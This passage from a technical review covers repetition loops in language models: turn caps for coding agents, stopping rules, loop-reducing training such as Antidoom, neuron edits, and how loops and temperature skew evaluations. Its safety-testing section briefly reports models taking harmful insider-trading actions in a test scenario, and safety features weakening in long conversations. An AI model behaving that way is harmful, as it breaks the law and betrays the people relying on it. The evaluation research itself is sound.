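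No published controlled experiment appears to have tested whether turn caps, break reminders or new-chat prompts prevent such spirals.

### Letting the model end the conversation

On August 15, 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end conversations in its consumer chat products. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* describes the feature as a last resort against persistent abuse or harmful requests, for use after several attempts at redirection have failed. Claude can also end a chat if the user asks. Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

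The tool came from Anthropic's research on the possible welfare of AI models, not from work on repetition. But it avoids two drawbacks of the Bing cap, because it has no fixed turn count and the user can edit an earlier message to continue from that point. Editing a message from before the trouble started keeps the useful context and removes the rest, much as rewinding does for a loop.

Letting a model leave a conversation with a copy of itself can also change how the conversation ends. Anthropic's May 2025 system card reports that when copies of Claude Opus 4 could end their conversation, they usually did so fairly early, before reaching the spiritual language or near-empty messages described in the previous section. This supports the earlier suggestion that the experimental setup contributes to such endings.

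### Step limits for coding agents

The best controlled evidence on turn limits comes from coding agents. In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) ran an agent on 100 real software problems with three models. They let it run without a limit and recorded how many turns each problem took. They then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those counts and told the agent after every step how many turns remained. The 75th percentile was about 64 turns for Claude 4 Sonnet, 45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66 for GPT-4.1.

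The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Gao and Peng calculated the column without reminders from the existing uncapped runs, counting a success as a failure if it had taken more turns than the cap.

| Model | No cap | 75th percentile, with reminders | 75th percentile, no reminders | 25th percentile, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75 | 71 | 63 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 65 | 54 | 26 |
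| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 57 | 54 | 49 |

With the turn limit at the 75th percentile, costs fell by 24% for Claude, 68% for Gemini and 38% for GPT-4.1. Gao and Peng call this limit a "sweet spot" and suggest that moderate pressure helped Gemini focus. On one problem, the uncapped agent spent 82 turns undoing and retrying its own faulty changes, while the capped agent found the right fix in 35.

Gemini's improvement is too small to show that caps help. Figures in *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) imply that the difference between two separate sets of 100 runs has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a gain of two problems, or a loss of four or five, could easily be chance. The cost savings and the losses under the tightest cap are much clearer.

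Gao and Peng also tried starting with a lower limit and extending it once if the agent had not finished. An agent that started at the 50th percentile and could continue to the 75th solved about as many problems as one that had the full allowance from the start, at 12% to 24% lower cost. The lower cost probably came from telling the agent that it had fewer turns. Gao and Peng attribute it to saving turns for difficult problems, but an agent with a fixed cap can also stop early on easy ones.

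Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EET*, later tested this approach with tighter limits and found a larger loss. They set the initial cap at the 25th percentile of turn counts from a different set of problems and extended it to the 50th. Costs fell by 41%, but the share of problems solved fell by 10.7 percentage points on average.

The losses also depend on whether the code is submitted when a run reaches the limit. In *Scrouting* (2026), a 50-turn cap stopped 17% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs and 37% of GPT-5.2's. Automatically submitting the code at that point saved 24 of Claude's 158 solutions and 33 of GPT-5.2's 139.

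Telling the agent about the limit also helps. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) added a running count of commands used because agents otherwise tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

### Choosing a cap from data

To choose a cap, a developer needs to know the distributions of when useful runs finish and when loops begin. *UserSWE* (2026) reports an example of the first, the share of tasks that coding agents resolve within each number of turns from one to eight. Running a loop detector on the same logs can show when loops begin. If most loops begin after nearly all useful work has finished, a cap between the two points does little harm. If the distributions overlap, any cap will cut off some useful runs or let some loops continue.

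Agents often start repeating themselves well before they could have finished useful work. *LoCoBench-Agent* (2025) found that agents increasingly reread files and repeated failed calls after about 12 turns. But half of Claude 4 Sonnet's runs in Gao and Peng's experiment took more than 52 turns, so a 12-turn cap would have stopped almost all of that work.

Runs used to choose a turn limit need a high limit themselves, because a low one can cut off useful work before its full length is known. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a 60-turn limit stopped 112 runs, disproportionately those with sparse instructions. When the researchers raised the limit to 120 turns, 108 of those runs completed successfully. The right limit may also differ between systems. In *ABSTRAL* (2026), a team of six agents hit a 20-turn limit on about 66% of tasks, partly because the agents spent many turns passing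 work to one another.

In this example with invented numbers, 900 runs finish successfully and 100 enter a loop around turn 30 and never leave it. Of the successful runs, 600 finish by turn 20, 810 by turn 40, 873 by turn 60, 891 by turn 80 and all 900 by turn 100. Each turn costs $0.10, and each finished task is worth $10. The table shows what the developer gains and pays by raising the cap, assuming that runs that finish within an interval use half of its turns on average.

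| Change in cap | Extra tasks finished | Value | Extra turns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 | 210 | $2,100 | 5,900 | $590 |
| 40 to 60 | 63 | $630 | 3,170 | $317 |
| 60 to 80 | 18 | $180 | 2,360 | $236 |
| 80 to 100 | 9 | $90 | 2,090 | $209 |

The best of these caps is 60 turns, which cuts off 27 runs that would have succeeded. If only 20 runs looped instead of 100, raising the cap from 60 to 80 would cost $76 and raising it from 80 to 100 would cost another $49, so both increases would be worth more than they cost.

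A detector that stopped every loop at turn 35 without false alarms would do better than any cap. It would save 25 turns per looping run compared with the 60-turn cap, or $250 in total. The developer could then raise the cap to 100 and recover the other 27 tasks for $45.

### Stopping when the work is done

A stopping rule can also be based on signs that the agent has finished. Yang and colleagues found that coding agents often keep working after their own tests pass. In one setup, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average after its first passing test, yet in at least 80% of these runs it submitted the same code it had when that test passed.

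Yang and colleagues tested a rule that stops the agent once its tests have passed twice on the same code. In 386 new runs, the rule cut the cost by 23% and the share of problems solved by 1 percentage point, though the results could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. The rule had little effect on models that seldom ran the project's tests successfully.

Guo and colleagues' method has the agent estimate its confidence after each code change or test, using a summary of a similar problem it solved before. On the four agent and model combinations where they could also test the turn cap, the method cut costs by 26% on average and barely changed the share of problems solved. The cap saved more money but reduced the share of problems solved far more.

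Asking the agent whether to stop worked poorly. After its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B agreed to submit in only 6% to 7% of cases, although its code was already correct in most cases when it continued. Hopeless runs are harder to recognize because they may never produce a passing test. Yang and colleagues calculate that stopping runs with perfect hindsight could save about 75% of this model's costs, with nearly half of the savings coming from abandoning runs that never succeed.

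Some runs reach the turn limit because the agent lacks a suitable tool. In *EfficientSkill* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash worked on spreadsheet tasks with long written instructions but no ready-made functions. It often replied without any code to run, which left the file unchanged and made another such reply more likely. Shorter instructions and working functions reduced the runs that hit the 20-turn limit from 45 to 18.

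## Training and weight edits that prevent loops

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged, so it is just as likely to loop in the next run. Developers who can change a model's weights can reduce that tendency directly. A model that rarely loops doesn't need a penalty that might distort its answers or a detector that might cut off a run that isn't looping, so training is the standard for judging run-time interruptions. As before, the number of answers the model finishes matters as well as the number of detected loops.

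Researchers have tried to train models not to repeat themselves since at least 2019, when Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues published *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. They added a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each wrong token that had already appeared in the text, where p is the token's probability. In greedy continuations of Wikipedia articles, this cut the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44% to 28%. A second stage, which penalized repeats in the model's own output, cut it to 6%, compared with 0.6% in human text. But Xu and colleagues found that the self-reinforcement effect survived unlikelihood training. Their method, DITTO, fills the context with copies of a sentence and trains the model to give each token half the probability it had in the previous copy. This reversed the effect, although 22% of four-word sequences still repeated. In *Repetition In Repetition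 Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues hid repeated phrases from the attention mechanism during training. The share of repeated word pairs fell from 47% to 10%, but perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 22 to 28.

### Training on the token that starts a loop

Liquid AI published a more targeted method, Antidoom, in July 2026. It changes the model's preferences only at the point where a loop begins:

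1. The model answers prompts chosen to provoke loops, at a low temperature.
2. A detector finds the answers that loop. The software then locates the first token of the first repeat, where the second copy begins, and marks it as rejected.
3. At the same position, the software collects the other tokens that the model considered most probable. It discards very short tokens and those without letters or numbers, and keeps up to 20 as chosen alternatives.
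4. The software balances the examples so that a few common tokens, such as "Wait" and "So", don't dominate them.
5. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains the model to prefer the chosen tokens to the rejected one at that position.

In the earlier crater example, the rejected token would be the "The" that opens the second copy. But "The" could also have opened a new and useful sentence, so the method sometimes discourages a harmless word. The fourth step therefore matters, because Liquid AI warns that suppressing common tokens too strongly makes the model's reasoning worse.

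Ordinary preference training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), compares two whole answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. If the worse answer is long and ends in a loop, DPO also lowers the relative probability of the sound reasoning before the loop. FTPO trains on one token position and spreads the probability over several alternatives, so it doesn't just replace one overused token with another.

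FTPO also limits how far the model's raw scores can move from their original values. The limit is loose for the chosen and rejected tokens and tight for the rest of the vocabulary. It applies to raw scores rather than probabilities because each raw score can change by itself. Probabilities must add up to 1, so changing one always affects others.

On hard mathematics and programming prompts, Antidoom reduced the loop rate of an early version of Liquid AI's own LFM2.5-2.6B from 10.2% to 1.4%. With greedy decoding, the rate for Qwen3.5-4B fell from 22.9% to 1%. Both results come from the method's developer. Unlike a rewind or a restart, the training is done only once. For the LFM model, collecting the examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took another one to two hours on a single GPU.

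Liquid AI usually stops training when the chosen tokens beat the rejected one in only 35% of the examples, which was typically enough to cut loop rates from 20% to 30% down to 1% or 2%. Longer training tended to degrade the model and often created new loops. Even a successful round can expose new loops, because the model now generates different text, in which other tokens can start a loop. A second round trains on these failures.

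### An independent test of Antidoom

Lazaridis and colleagues applied the procedure to Qwen3.5-4B and tested it on 400 prompts held out from training. The temperature was close to zero, and answers could run to 4,000 tokens. The table also includes an edit to 100 of the model's neurons, described below. It shows the loops found by Liquid AI's detector and accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

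| Version of the model | Loops in 400 runs | Runs that ended naturally | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 95 | 88.2% |
| Antidoom, stopped early | 0 | 189 | 89.8% |
| Antidoom, one full pass | 26 | Not reported | 15.4% |
| Edit to 100 neurons | 104 | 166 | 95.2% |

In the test, Antidoom with early stopping removed every detected loop and doubled the number of answers that ended naturally. But after a full pass through the same examples, the model had lost most of its ability in mathematics.

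But removing a loop often didn't produce a finished answer. Of the 181 runs that had looped, only 68 ended naturally after training, and the other 113 still reached the token limit. Some of those 113 may have been making progress on a long solution and others repeating the same ideas in different words.

Antidoom didn't help Gemma 4's E4B model. The model looped in 18 of 96 runs both before and after training, because training removed four loops but introduced four new ones. The procedure had found only about 2,000 training examples for this model, compared with 20,000 for Qwen. The test also used long lists of facts, which may cause a different kind of failure than the training prompts do.

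### Entering a loop and staying in it

Antidoom mainly targets the entry into a loop, since the context contains only one copy of the repeated text at the position it trains. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied entry and persistence separately in pruned models, which have had some weights removed to save memory and computing time. Pruning made loops much more common. When continuing Wikipedia text for 200 tokens with greedy decoding, a Llama model produced mostly repetitive text in 27% of runs before pruning and about 63% after pruning and retraining.

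To test how much a loop depends on how it starts, the researchers took looping outputs from the unpruned model, replaced the first two tokens of the loop with other highly probable ones, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling. The greedy result is better evidence because an unchanged greedy run would have looped again. A sampled run might have stopped looping by chance without the replacement, and the researchers report no control for this.

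They describe the two stages with a simple formula:

P(repetitive text) ≤ R × ρ^ℓ

R is the probability of entering a loop, ρ is the highest probability that the next token continues it, and ℓ is the number of consecutive loop tokens that makes a text count as repetitive. If ℓ is 30, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the estimated probability of repetitive text by 71%, while halving R cuts it by only 50%. The formula allows for just one loop entry per run, but a model that leaves one loop can enter another, so the estimate is an approximation and not a strict upper limit.

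The first of their two methods, FOCUS, changes how the pruned model learns from the original, which acts as its teacher. Ordinary distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probability, q, for every token. FOCUS multiplies each token's part of the training loss by a weight:

w(q) = q^β + (1 − q)^γ

Lee and colleagues explain that this emphasizes tokens to which the teacher gives a high probability and keeps the student from choosing tokens to which it gives a low one. The formula suggests that FOCUS may instead help by flattening some of the teacher's distributions, which leaves more ways out of a loop. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each. With both exponents at 15, the value the researchers used for β, the student's new target is about 0.68 for the first token and 0.03 for each of the others.

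The second method, RePAIR, resembles Antidoom. It cuts a pruned model's looping answer just before the first repetition and has the unpruned model write a better continuation. The pruned model then learns to give this continuation a higher average probability per token than the looping one, by a set margin. Unlike FTPO, RePAIR trains on everything after the cut, and it needs a second model that loops less.

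The table shows results for a Llama-3.1-8B model after the researchers pruned its layers by 25%. The model wrote 100-token continuations using top-p sampling at 0.9.

| Training after pruning | Repetitive outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 7.3% | 21.69 |
| Distillation and unlikelihood training | 5.4% | 21.67 |
| Distillation and DITTO | 5.3% | 22.07 |
| Distillation and RePAIR | 2.2% | 22.05 |
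| FOCUS | 1.7% | 22.32 |
| FOCUS and DITTO | 0.5% | 22.88 |
| FOCUS and RePAIR | 0.6% | 23.12 |

Both new methods reduced repetition more than the older ones, with a small increase in perplexity. But with FOCUS, DITTO worked about as well as RePAIR. In a separate comparison without distillation, the share of repeated four-token sequences fell from 9.7% to 6.5% after DPO and to 5.5% after RePAIR. This gives some support to training on the start of the loop, though DPO also achieved most of the reduction.

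To measure how strongly loops persist, Lee and colleagues placed ten copies of a sentence in the context and recorded the probability of the next repeated token. The probability rose quickly to a high level after ordinary distillation, rose more slowly after FOCUS, and was lowest with both new methods. So these methods also weaken loops that have already started.

The improvement in the text itself is less clear. An AI judge preferred FOCUS to ordinary distillation in 40.1% of comparisons and preferred ordinary distillation in another 40.1%. The outputs were 100 tokens long, so the results don't establish whether the benefit lasts through thousands of tokens of reasoning.

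### Finding neurons to edit in Gemma 4

Developers can also change selected weights by hand, without training. Lazaridis and colleagues did this in four Gemma 4 models. They first recorded a looping run, switched off parts of each layer in turn and measured the effect on the probability of the loop's next token. This suggested which layers to examine. In three of the models, they then gave every neuron in a candidate layer a score:

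Δ(n) = −Σₚ aₙ(p) × ∂log P(t) / ∂aₙ(p)

Here aₙ(p) is the activation of neuron n at position p, and P(t) is the probability of the loop token t. The score estimates how much log P(t) would change if the neuron contributed nothing. A score of −0.2, for example, means removing the neuron would multiply the loop token's probability by about 0.82, so the neuron makes the loop token more likely.

The 26B model has a different structure, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. The researchers looked for experts that the router used much more often during a loop than before it. Three of them went from handling under 6% of tokens to over 60%.

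The researchers used the rankings only to find candidates, then tried zeroing, reversing or amplifying the highest-ranked units and kept the edits that worked best on complete answers. In E2B, reversing a single neuron eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 runs used to choose the edit. On 96 new runs, the same edit only reduced loops from 6 to 4, removing five and creating three. A two-neuron version of the edit did better.

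The table shows results for the final edits on new runs. As a control, the researchers tested five random edits per model, each matching the selected edit in kind, size and layers.

| Model | Selected edit | Loops before, in 96 runs | Loops after | Average with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed, 1 amplified | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 3 neurons zeroed | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | 3 experts switched off | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
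| 31B | 1,062 neurons zeroed | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |
| All four | | 46 of 384 | 12 of 384 | 33.4 of 384 |

The selected edits clearly outperformed the random ones in E4B, and in 31B when the model reasoned before answering. In 26B, they did no better than the random ones. Random edits accounted for more than a third of the overall reduction, so comparing 46 with 12 overstates how much the choice of neurons mattered.

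The test also covered a narrow range of tasks. Four of its six prompts were rewordings of prompts used to choose the edits, and all the loops occurred on those four. General ability tests showed no clear losses, but E2B finished only 81 of 96 answers after the edit, down from 90.

The edits don't show that the researchers found the source of the loops. When they repeated the ranking on six looping runs each from E4B and 31B, the most influential layer never matched the one they had edited. Even between runs of the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. In 31B, editing only the neurons that ranked highly on both of two prompts still left 9 to 11 loops in 64 runs, while editing all the neurons on the combined lists left none. Different loops seem to depend on partly different neurons, so an edit chosen from a few prompts may miss loops on other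 prompts.

### When the missing fact is still missing

The long runs described earlier exposed another problem in the larger models. Lazaridis and colleagues repeated these runs with the edited versions. The table shows how the 48 runs of each version ended when no repetition penalty was used.

| Model | Version | Verbatim or list-collapse loop | Endless self-correction | Ended naturally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
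| 26B | Original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B | Edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B | Original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B | Edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits roughly halved the detected loops, but both models finished fewer answers. An edit, like a penalty, can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned.

The edit to 31B also seems to have damaged a useful behavior. With the shorter budget of about 4,000 tokens, the original model completed the constellation list in five of eight runs, usually after the alphabet check described earlier. The edited model completed it in only one run, and in the others it skipped the check and kept correcting itself. In 26B, switching off experts linked to self-correction caused new loops on a prompt that had worked before, which suggests that the model also uses those experts for ordinary checking.

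The mild repetition penalty described earlier, a run-time setting, helped more here than the edits did. With the penalty alone, the 26B model finished 29 answers and the 31B model finished 18. Adding the edits raised these counts only slightly, to 32 and 22.

### What still needs a run-time safeguard

For developers who can change a model's weights, Antidoom with early stopping has the strongest evidence for removing verbatim loops in reasoning. Some risk remains, and it grows with the number of times an agent calls the model. If each call has a 1.4% chance of looping, independently of the others, an agent that makes 50 calls has a 51% chance of at least one loop. At the original rate of 10.2%, a loop would be almost certain.

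A detector is therefore still useful after training, but a larger share of its alarms will be false. Suppose it catches 90% of loops and wrongly flags 1% of other runs. If training reduces the share of runs that loop from 10.2% to 1.4%, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 91% to 56%. Rewinding a short distance would then be a safer response to an alarm than ending the run, because nearly half of the flagged runs would not be looping.

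A repetition detector can't replace a token limit. In the independent test of Antidoom, 211 of the 400 runs reached the limit even though the detector found no loops in any of them. If a model is stuck on a fact, the software could let it look the fact up.

Training may also protect less when the context is already full of copies, for example because a user has pasted in a looping answer. Antidoom trains the model at the first repeat, and neither Liquid AI nor Lazaridis and colleagues report a test that starts from an established loop. Deleting the copies is the more direct remedy in that case, and users of hosted models, who can't change the weights, have to rely on such measures anyway.

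## How loops and loop-breaking settings distort evaluations

Benchmark scores usually count only correct answers. A model that could have solved a problem but looped until it reached the output limit gets no credit for it, just like a model that made a mistake. Loops can therefore make a strong model look weak, and a setting that prevents them can seem to improve reasoning.

### How a loop becomes a wrong answer

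A typical mathematics test tells the model to put its final answer in a box. The grading software extracts the contents of the box and compares them with the correct answer. If a loop uses up the output budget before the model boxes an answer, the software finds nothing to extract and marks the problem wrong.

Suppose A is a model's accuracy on the runs it finishes and L is the share of runs it loses to loops. Its score is then:

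S = A × (1 − L)

| Model | Accuracy on finished runs | Runs lost to loops | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 70% | 20% | 56% |
| Weaker | 65% | 2% | 63.7% |

The weaker model ranks first by almost eight points. That ranking may be right for someone choosing a model to use as it is, since a missing answer is no use. It is misleading for someone who can prevent the loops or wants to know which model reasons better.

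But the stronger model would probably score below 70% without loops. Most of the models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped more on hard problems, so the problems a model finishes tend to be easier than average. If the stronger model would have solved 40% of the problems it looped on, its score without loops would be 64%, about the same as the weaker model's.

### Looping runs that still score

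The formula also assumes that every looping run fails, which is often untrue. In *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, the developer jiguack applied Liquid AI's loop training to Qwen3.5-9B and tested the resulting model on 153 mathematics problems not used in that training.

| Output limit | Version | Accuracy | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 tokens | Untrained | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| | Untrained, repetition penalty 1.10 | 63.4% | 12.4% |
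| About 32,000 tokens | Untrained | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| | Trained | 86.9% | 34.0% |
| | Trained, repetition penalty 1.10 | 85.0% | 16.3% |

With the longer limit, the untrained model solved 111 problems but had only 65 runs without a loop, so at least 46 runs contained a loop and still counted as correct. In 18 runs, the model found the right answer and then kept rechecking it until the limit. One of these runs went through the same 228-word cycle 71 times. The score doesn't reflect this repetition, although the user still pays for the extra text.

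The untrained model looped more often with the longer limit, probably because longer runs have more time to enter a loop, but its accuracy still rose by 17 points. A loop rate therefore means little unless the output limit is reported with it. Fewer loops also don't guarantee more correct answers. Adding the penalty to the trained model halved its loop rate but left its accuracy about the same.

Scores also depend on what the software does at the cutoff. In another test, jiguack used software that ended the reasoning when the budget ran out and opened an answer box, so the model only had to fill in the value. This raised the untrained model's score on 49 competition problems from 55.1% to 71.4%. Of the 22 runs that had failed to finish, 8 now gave correct answers, and the 27 answers that were already right stayed right.

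A grading error can give a looping model credit. The correct answer to one problem was the word "east", but the grading software deleted text answers before comparing them, which left an empty string. The untrained model never finished and gave no answer, so the software counted a match. The trained versions answered "East" and got no credit. The bug could affect 4 of the 153 problems.

Reasoning models add another complication, because the software has to separate the reasoning from the final answer before grading. On the discussion page for Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B*, a team trying to reproduce published results reports that Qwen3.5-4B scored 86%, 61.5% or 16% on the IFStruct test, depending only on how the software handled thinking and separated it from the answer. The team used the same weights and random seeds each time. Liquid AI had published a score of 36.25%.

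### Scores by temperature before and after loop training

Liquid AI tested models at several temperatures before and after Antidoom, its training to reduce loops. Before training, the early version of LFM2.5-2.6B scored higher as the temperature rose and the loop rate fell. After training, it scored best with near-greedy sampling and worse at a temperature of 1.0. Qwen3.5-4B showed the same pattern, with the largest gains from training at low temperatures.

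A common explanation for the benefit of high temperatures is that randomness lets a reasoning model explore more approaches. Liquid AI suggests that this confuses exploration with loop avoidance. An example with invented numbers shows how the best temperature can change when the loops disappear:

| Temperature | Accuracy on finished runs | Loop rate before training | Score before training | Score without loops |
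|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 20% | 56% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 66% | 2% | 64.7% | 66% |

Before training, the higher temperature makes the model's reasoning slightly worse, but it raises the score by almost nine points because it prevents loops. The example again assumes that the model would do as well on the problems it looped on as on the others.

Liquid AI's results are good evidence that loop avoidance accounts for part of the benefit of random sampling in these two models. They don't show that near-greedy sampling is best for reasoning models in general. The models have only about 2.6 and 4 billion parameters, and Liquid AI was testing its own method, Antidoom. Antidoom also trains on loops that occur at low temperature, so it may improve low-temperature answers in particular. A test without any training could compare temperatures using only the problems on which the model never loops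 at any temperature tested, although these would mostly be easier problems.

Liquid AI recommends a temperature of 0.1 for the released version of *LFM2.5-2.6B*, which fits the result. But it also recommends a repetition penalty of 1.1, which its post on Antidoom calls a "band-aid solution" that can degrade performance. The company was evidently not confident enough in the training to drop the penalty.

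### What developers recommend

Developers of larger open models recommend more random sampling. Alibaba's Qwen team recommended a temperature of 0.6 for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and warned that greedy decoding could cause endless repetition. The table compares Qwen3-8B's successors with DeepSeek's models and the small Liquid AI model.

| Model and use | Temperature | Top-p | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
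| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 1.0 | 0.95 | Presence, 1.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking | 1.0 | 0.95 | None |
| Qwen3.8-27B, not thinking | 0.7 | 0.80 | Presence, 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, agents | 1.0 | 0.95 | None listed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, other uses | 1.0 | 1.0 | None listed |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 1.0 | 1.0 | None listed |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 0.1 | Not listed | Multiplicative, 1.1 |

Qwen recommended a presence penalty for thinking mode in Qwen3.5 but not in Qwen3.8, which came out in August 2026. Users of Qwen3.8 can still raise the penalty to as much as 2 if the model repeats itself endlessly, but Qwen warns that raising it may make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. DeepSeek gives no warning about loops for V4-Pro.

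Model developers recommend output limits far above those in many tests. DeepSeek recommends up to 384,000 tokens for V4-Pro's two higher levels of reasoning effort, and Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* guide repeats DeepSeek's advice to allow that model at least 256,000. For agent tasks, Qwen recommends about 262,000 tokens for Qwen3.8's reasoning and another 131,000 for the final response.

### Comparing models under one setting

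Giving every model the same settings seems fair, but each choice favors some models:

- **Greedy decoding** makes results easier to reproduce but penalizes models that loop at low temperature. A greedy comparison of OpenThinker3-1.5B with its teacher, for example, would measure their difference in looping as well as in reasoning.
- **A temperature of 1.0 with no penalty** matches the advice for DeepSeek's models and for Qwen3.8 in thinking mode. But it removes a safeguard from Qwen3.5 and runs LFM2.5-2.6B at ten times its recommended temperature.
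- **A multiplicative penalty** can affect models very differently at the same value, as Hollows found.
- **A short output limit** favors models that write short answers, even if none of them loops.

A model that runs out of tokens while still reasoning is easy to mistake for one stuck in a loop. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, describes how the model used up a default limit of 8,192 tokens thinking about even mundane problems. Raising the limit to 262,144 tokens solved this. One drawing of a pelican on a bicycle took 22,276 tokens of reasoning, so the default limit would have cut the model off before it drew anything.

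Testing each model with its developer's recommended settings is closer to how people use the models, but the recommendations aren't always clear. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the user PhilippeEiffel pointed out that the model card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gives both 0.95 and 1.0 as the top-p for the same mode. Developers may also choose settings that do well on popular benchmarks. The safest approach is to test each model with its recommended settings and with one set of settings shared by all the models, then check whether the ranking changes.

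The server may not apply the requested settings. The team on the LFM2.5-2.6B page found that Liquid AI's public test code requests a temperature of 0.001, but the server software raises it to 0.01. The team scored 49.43% on a test of tool use, compared with the published 56.88%. Decoding is nearly greedy at both temperatures, so this change alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

Decoding settings also affect tests of loop remedies. Liquid AI measured Antidoom's effect on Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding. Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty for the 9B model in the same series. With those settings, the 4B model would probably loop less before Antidoom training and gain less from it.

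### Temperature and loops in safety tests

Raising the temperature to prevent loops can also change how often a model behaves harmfully. *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) tested six leading models on an insider-trading scenario. Between temperatures of 0 and 0.7, violations by the DeepSeek and Qwen models rose from roughly 3–5% to 30–50%. Mistral's model had a high violation rate that fell at higher temperatures, while the Claude and GPT models refused at every setting.

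The temperature formula can explain both directions. If a model's decision depends on one token and the harmful option has a probability of 40%, greedy decoding never chooses it, while sampling at a temperature of 0.7 chooses it about 36% of the time. At 60%, greedy decoding always chooses it, and sampling at 0.7 does so about 64% of the time. A test at temperature 0 can therefore make a model look much safer or much more dangerous than it is for users with other settings.

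Loops can also make a model look safer. A stuck model usually can't complete a harmful task, and a test that counts only harmful actions scores the run as safe. If 40% of runs end in a loop and the model takes the harmful action in 30% of the rest, the measured rate is 18%. Fixing the loops could then raise the measured rate to 30%, even if the model is no more likely to take the harmful action in the runs it finishes.

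Loops are unlikely to account for most of the increase that Henselmans and Prinzhorn found. They could produce a tenfold difference on their own only if about nine in ten runs at a temperature of 0 had failed to finish.

### Conversation length in safety tests

Some behavior appears only late in a conversation. A five-turn test could have missed the themes of cosmic unity that copies of Claude Opus 4 usually reached by turn 30, or the weakening of safety features in long conversations, which OpenAI has acknowledged. A single-prompt test can't detect the loss of accuracy over several turns that Laban and colleagues found in 2025.

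A very long test can reveal something about a model without measuring what users are likely to encounter. In Anthropic's 2026 test, copies of Claude Mythos Preview often exchanged circular goodbyes while the software kept prompting them for replies, at a point when a person would normally have left.

Suppose an unwanted behavior never occurs in the first 20 turns, then has a 5% chance of starting at each later turn. It would never appear in a 10-turn test, but it would appear in 40% of 30-turn conversations and 98% of 100-turn conversations. If 2% of real conversations last 30 turns and the rest end by turn 20, the behavior occurs in 0.8% of all real conversations, or 8,000 per million.

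To estimate the rate for users, a tester needs two distributions:

Rate for users = Σₙ f(n) × F(n)

Here f(n) is the share of real conversations that last exactly n turns, and F(n) is the chance that the behavior has appeared by turn n. One long test can supply F(n) for every shorter length if the tester records the turn when the behavior first appears. The estimate will be too low if the people who have long conversations are also the ones most likely to trigger the behavior.

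Testers should also count affected conversations rather than affected messages. If a model gets stuck repeating one harmful sentence for 100 turns, counting messages would record a single failure as 100.

The test should also handle context the way the product does. If a chat service summarizes old messages after 50 turns but the test keeps them all, the model's behavior in the two can differ from that point on.

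### What to report

A reader needs the following details to judge whether loops, or the measures against them, affected a result:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Loop rate | Share of runs with a loop, the detector's rule and its known errors |
| Truncation rate | Output limit, share of runs that reached it with and without a detected loop, and how the grader scored them |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, cutoffs and penalties that the server actually applied |
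| Resets and caps | When the software removes, summarizes or inserts text, the turn limit, and whether the model can end the conversation |
| Effect of the remedy | Results with and without it on the same problems |

For the last item, the number of problems that changed in each direction is more informative than the two averages. With the 32,000-token limit, jiguack's trained model solved 25 problems that the untrained one missed, and missed 3 that the untrained one solved. If training had no effect, each of these 28 problems would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

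The test problems must also be separate from those used to develop the remedy. In jiguack's first test, 70 of the 100 problems had supplied training examples. A retest on problems not used for training found a similar gain, but scores with and without the remedy were both about seven points lower.

Testers should also repeat the whole procedure, because chance affects training as well as sampling. When jiguack ran the same configuration twice with the same seed, the two versions scored 66 and 72 on 100 problems. Like Kaplanski's stochastic floor, that gap shows how much results can differ without any deliberate change.
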